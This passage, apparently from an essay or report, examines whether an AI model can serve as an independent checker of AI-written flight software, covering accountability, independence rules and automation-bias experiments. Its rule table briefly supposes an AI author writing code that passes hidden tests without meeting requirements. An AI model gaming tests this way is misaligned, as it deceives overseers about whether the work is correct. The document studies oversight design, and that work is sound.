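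False alarms also weaken this power. If a checker raises as many false alarms as the same-model checker did in Sion and April's experiment, the team will get used to overriding them.

Sion and April's remedy is to let the program's author dispute the checker's findings. The checker returns a counterexample, which gives the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it breaks, but not the test itself or a suggested repair. The author can reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification, and a person can settle the dispute. One such rejection exposed the defect in the researchers' own test program.

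Another approach keeps the decision away from language models. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a small model helps propose how to set up a sensor, but a conventional program releases the plan only if two facts about the sensor follow from the wording of the requirement, regardless of how confident the model is. This works because the decision left to the program is so narrow.

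### Having someone who answers

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the forum can ask for information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and impose sanctions. Kun thinks too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions.

A regulator can question a language model, although the model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. Sanctions are harder to make effective, because an engineer who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, while withdrawing a model mainly protects its future users.

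A company can be accountable in an AI system's place, as the FAA expects when it holds the system's designer and maintainer accountable. But if a manufacturer writes the altitude program with one model and reviews it with another, the same manager may be accountable for both the program and the review. A check is independent only if someone outside the team that wrote the program is accountable for the check.

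### Four arrangements

The table applies the conditions to four ways of using a model as the checker. The authoring team configures and runs the model in every column except the last, where a separate assurance team with its own manager and budget chooses the model, writes its instructions and reports the results.

| Condition | Same model, fresh context | Another model, same developer | Another developer's model | Model run by a separate team |
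| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct from the author | met, on a literal reading | met | met | met |
| No shared sources of error | failed | probably failed | unknown | unknown, or failed if it is the author's model |
| No stake and no steering | failed | failed | failed | steering: met; training: unknown |
| Can stop the work | failed | failed | failed | met, if the team can block release |
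| Someone separate answers | failed | failed | failed | met, if the team names a person |

Switching to another developer's model may improve only the row on shared errors, and a team has to measure those errors to know whether it did. Bringing in a separate team improves three rows, even if that team uses the same model as the author.

A Level A project should have both a separate team and a checker with different blind spots, because the first protects better against pressure to deliver and the second against honest misreadings.

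In the last column, people meet most of the conditions. They write the instructions, delay the release and answer to the regulator, while the model reads the code. The arrangement could therefore just as accurately be called a human checker with a tool.

### Three views of the checker's status

#### AI is a tool

The FAA says that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. EASA would likewise treat AI as a tool, and would qualify it when nobody fully and independently verifies its outputs. On this view, people remain responsible, and the question is whether the tool is good enough for its task.

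The weakness of this view is that qualification examines one tool at a time. A company could qualify one model to write code and another to review it, and both could still miss the same faults, like the generator and checker that shared a parser. Regulators could largely address this by also asking for Ghanem's ratio, or a similar measure, whenever one AI tool checks another's output.

#### Independence needs new rules for agents

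Sion and April adapt IEEE's three kinds of independence. Their technical independence requires context separation. They add five rules:

| Rule | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The author's own tests never count as evidence by themselves. | They may repeat the author's misreading or leave out what the author overlooked. |
| The author does not see the checker's tests. | It could write a program that passes them without meeting the requirements. |
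| The checker writes its first tests before it sees the program. | The program could influence how it reads the specification. |
| The checker does not repair faults. | It would become a second author. |
| The report lists what remains unverified, and a person decides on release. | A single verdict would hide the gaps. |

A person also approves a "Verification Contract" before coding starts, which lists what the checker must demonstrate for each requirement, for example that the altitude warning is off at exactly 10,000 feet. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, so people can still read it when models produce more code than anyone can review.

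The rule about writing tests first has some experimental support. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one service's specification. A same-model checker that read the specification before the program questioned one of these points in all five runs and another in three, while a copy that saw the program from the start questioned neither. A similar question about "above" could expose the altitude error before it reached the code. But the other provider's model also read the specification first and never raised either point, and five runs on one service is a small sample.

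The experiment compared contexts, models and reading orders. It did not test the managerial and incentive rules, because the researchers configured all the checkers themselves. Sion and April treat using a different model as optional, whereas Ghanem would want proof that two copies of the same model don't share too many errors.

#### Only an accountable person can be the checker

*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) states this view best. It distinguishes correctness from accountability and argues that even if AI could verify its own output perfectly, high-stakes work would still need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Improving the models wouldn't refute this argument, because it already allows for a model that makes no mistakes.

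Ghanem argues that accountability has an effect before anything goes wrong, because people who expect to justify a decision take more care over it. Ghanem offers this as an answer to the objection that a person who endorses a perfect check adds nothing except someone to blame. A perfect check also only compares the work with a specification, so somebody still has to decide whether the specification asks for the right thing.

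These are good reasons for a person to answer for the check, but not for that person to carry it out. The head of an assurance team could answer for a model's reviews if she had chosen the model, tested it on known faults and decided where to rely on it. Ghanem similarly wants people to own the specification, answer for the outcome and be able to stop the work, but not necessarily to approve each step. He also notes that the argument rests on present law, which a country could change.

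Some rules already assign checking to people. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm an identification, and the Federal Reserve assigns effective challenge to "individuals".

### When a person signs the AI's check

A common compromise is for a model to do the review and a person to sign it. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), software developers expected people to remain accountable as automation increased, and some described a new task, to "review the AI review".

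The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for contributors, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. The signature makes that person accountable as the code's author, but the project still needs someone else to check the code independently.

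#### How often people catch wrong advice

Researchers call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

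| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, though, so the result may not apply to a real product that people have used for months.

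Recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

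Harmful switches made up about 7% of the 560 assessments. This understates the risk from wrong advice, because the total includes cases in which the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A signer who distrusts the AI system may therefore reject correct findings.

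Expertise and motivation probably explain part of the variation in findings on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

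Engineers who review flight software are experts at their own jobs, so the lower figures may be a better guide. But their work is laborious, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to advice more as it becomes harder to check. It adds that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

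These experiments mostly gave people a wrong answer to reject. If a model overlooks the altitude fault, the engineer receives a report with no findings and has nothing to reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* did not cover this kind of mistake, so its low percentages may be too optimistic for code review.

#### When the signature adds a second check

Suppose a model misses 40% of the faults in a set of programs, an engineer working alone would miss 30%, and their misses are independent. The team corrects every fault that either finds.

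| What the engineer does before signing | Faults that remain |
| --- | --- |
| Reads only the model's report | 40% |
| Also reviews one program in five herself | about 34% |
| Also reviews every program herself | 12% |

If she reads only the model's report, her signature makes her responsible but doesn't remove any faults. Her own reviews would also help less than the table suggests if she tends to miss the same faults as the model or reads its report first.

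Ghanem lists the conditions a human review must meet before it can add independence. The reviewer must be able to do the task unaided, have enough time and evidence, and record her judgement before seeing the model's. She should regularly encounter seeded faults so that she stays alert. She also needs to be outside the team that builds or runs the model, and able to stop the work.

Recording a judgement first does not fully protect it from the AI's influence, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up 38 correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. A project could require that any fault the engineer has recorded stays open until someone shows that the code is right, even if the model's report lists no faults.

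An auditor can also compare how often the engineer overrules the model with how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model passes a faulty program in 10% of its reviews, and the engineer is supposed to catch 70% of those errors. Over 200 reviews, she should overrule it about 14 times. If she never does, she almost certainly wasn't reviewing as carefully as claimed, because an engineer who was would have only about a one in two million chance of going 200 reviews without an objection.

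*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) applies a similar test to the reviewers of scientific papers. A reviewer may adopt a criticism that a model wrote if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. A record of AI use can show where the criticism came from, but not whether she has met those conditions. An auditor could ask the engineer who signed the altitude review why the warning should be off at exactly 10,000 feet. A good answer would show that she understands the requirement, but she might have worked it out only after signing.

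A model can produce reports faster than anyone can carefully check them. Ghanem predicts that when there are many routine decisions, auditing a sample thoroughly will catch more errors than approving each one quickly, but he presents this as an untested hypothesis. Sampling could suit an office program whose faults are easy to reverse, but it would not be enough for a Level A flight program, because DO-178C requires a separate check of all the source code.
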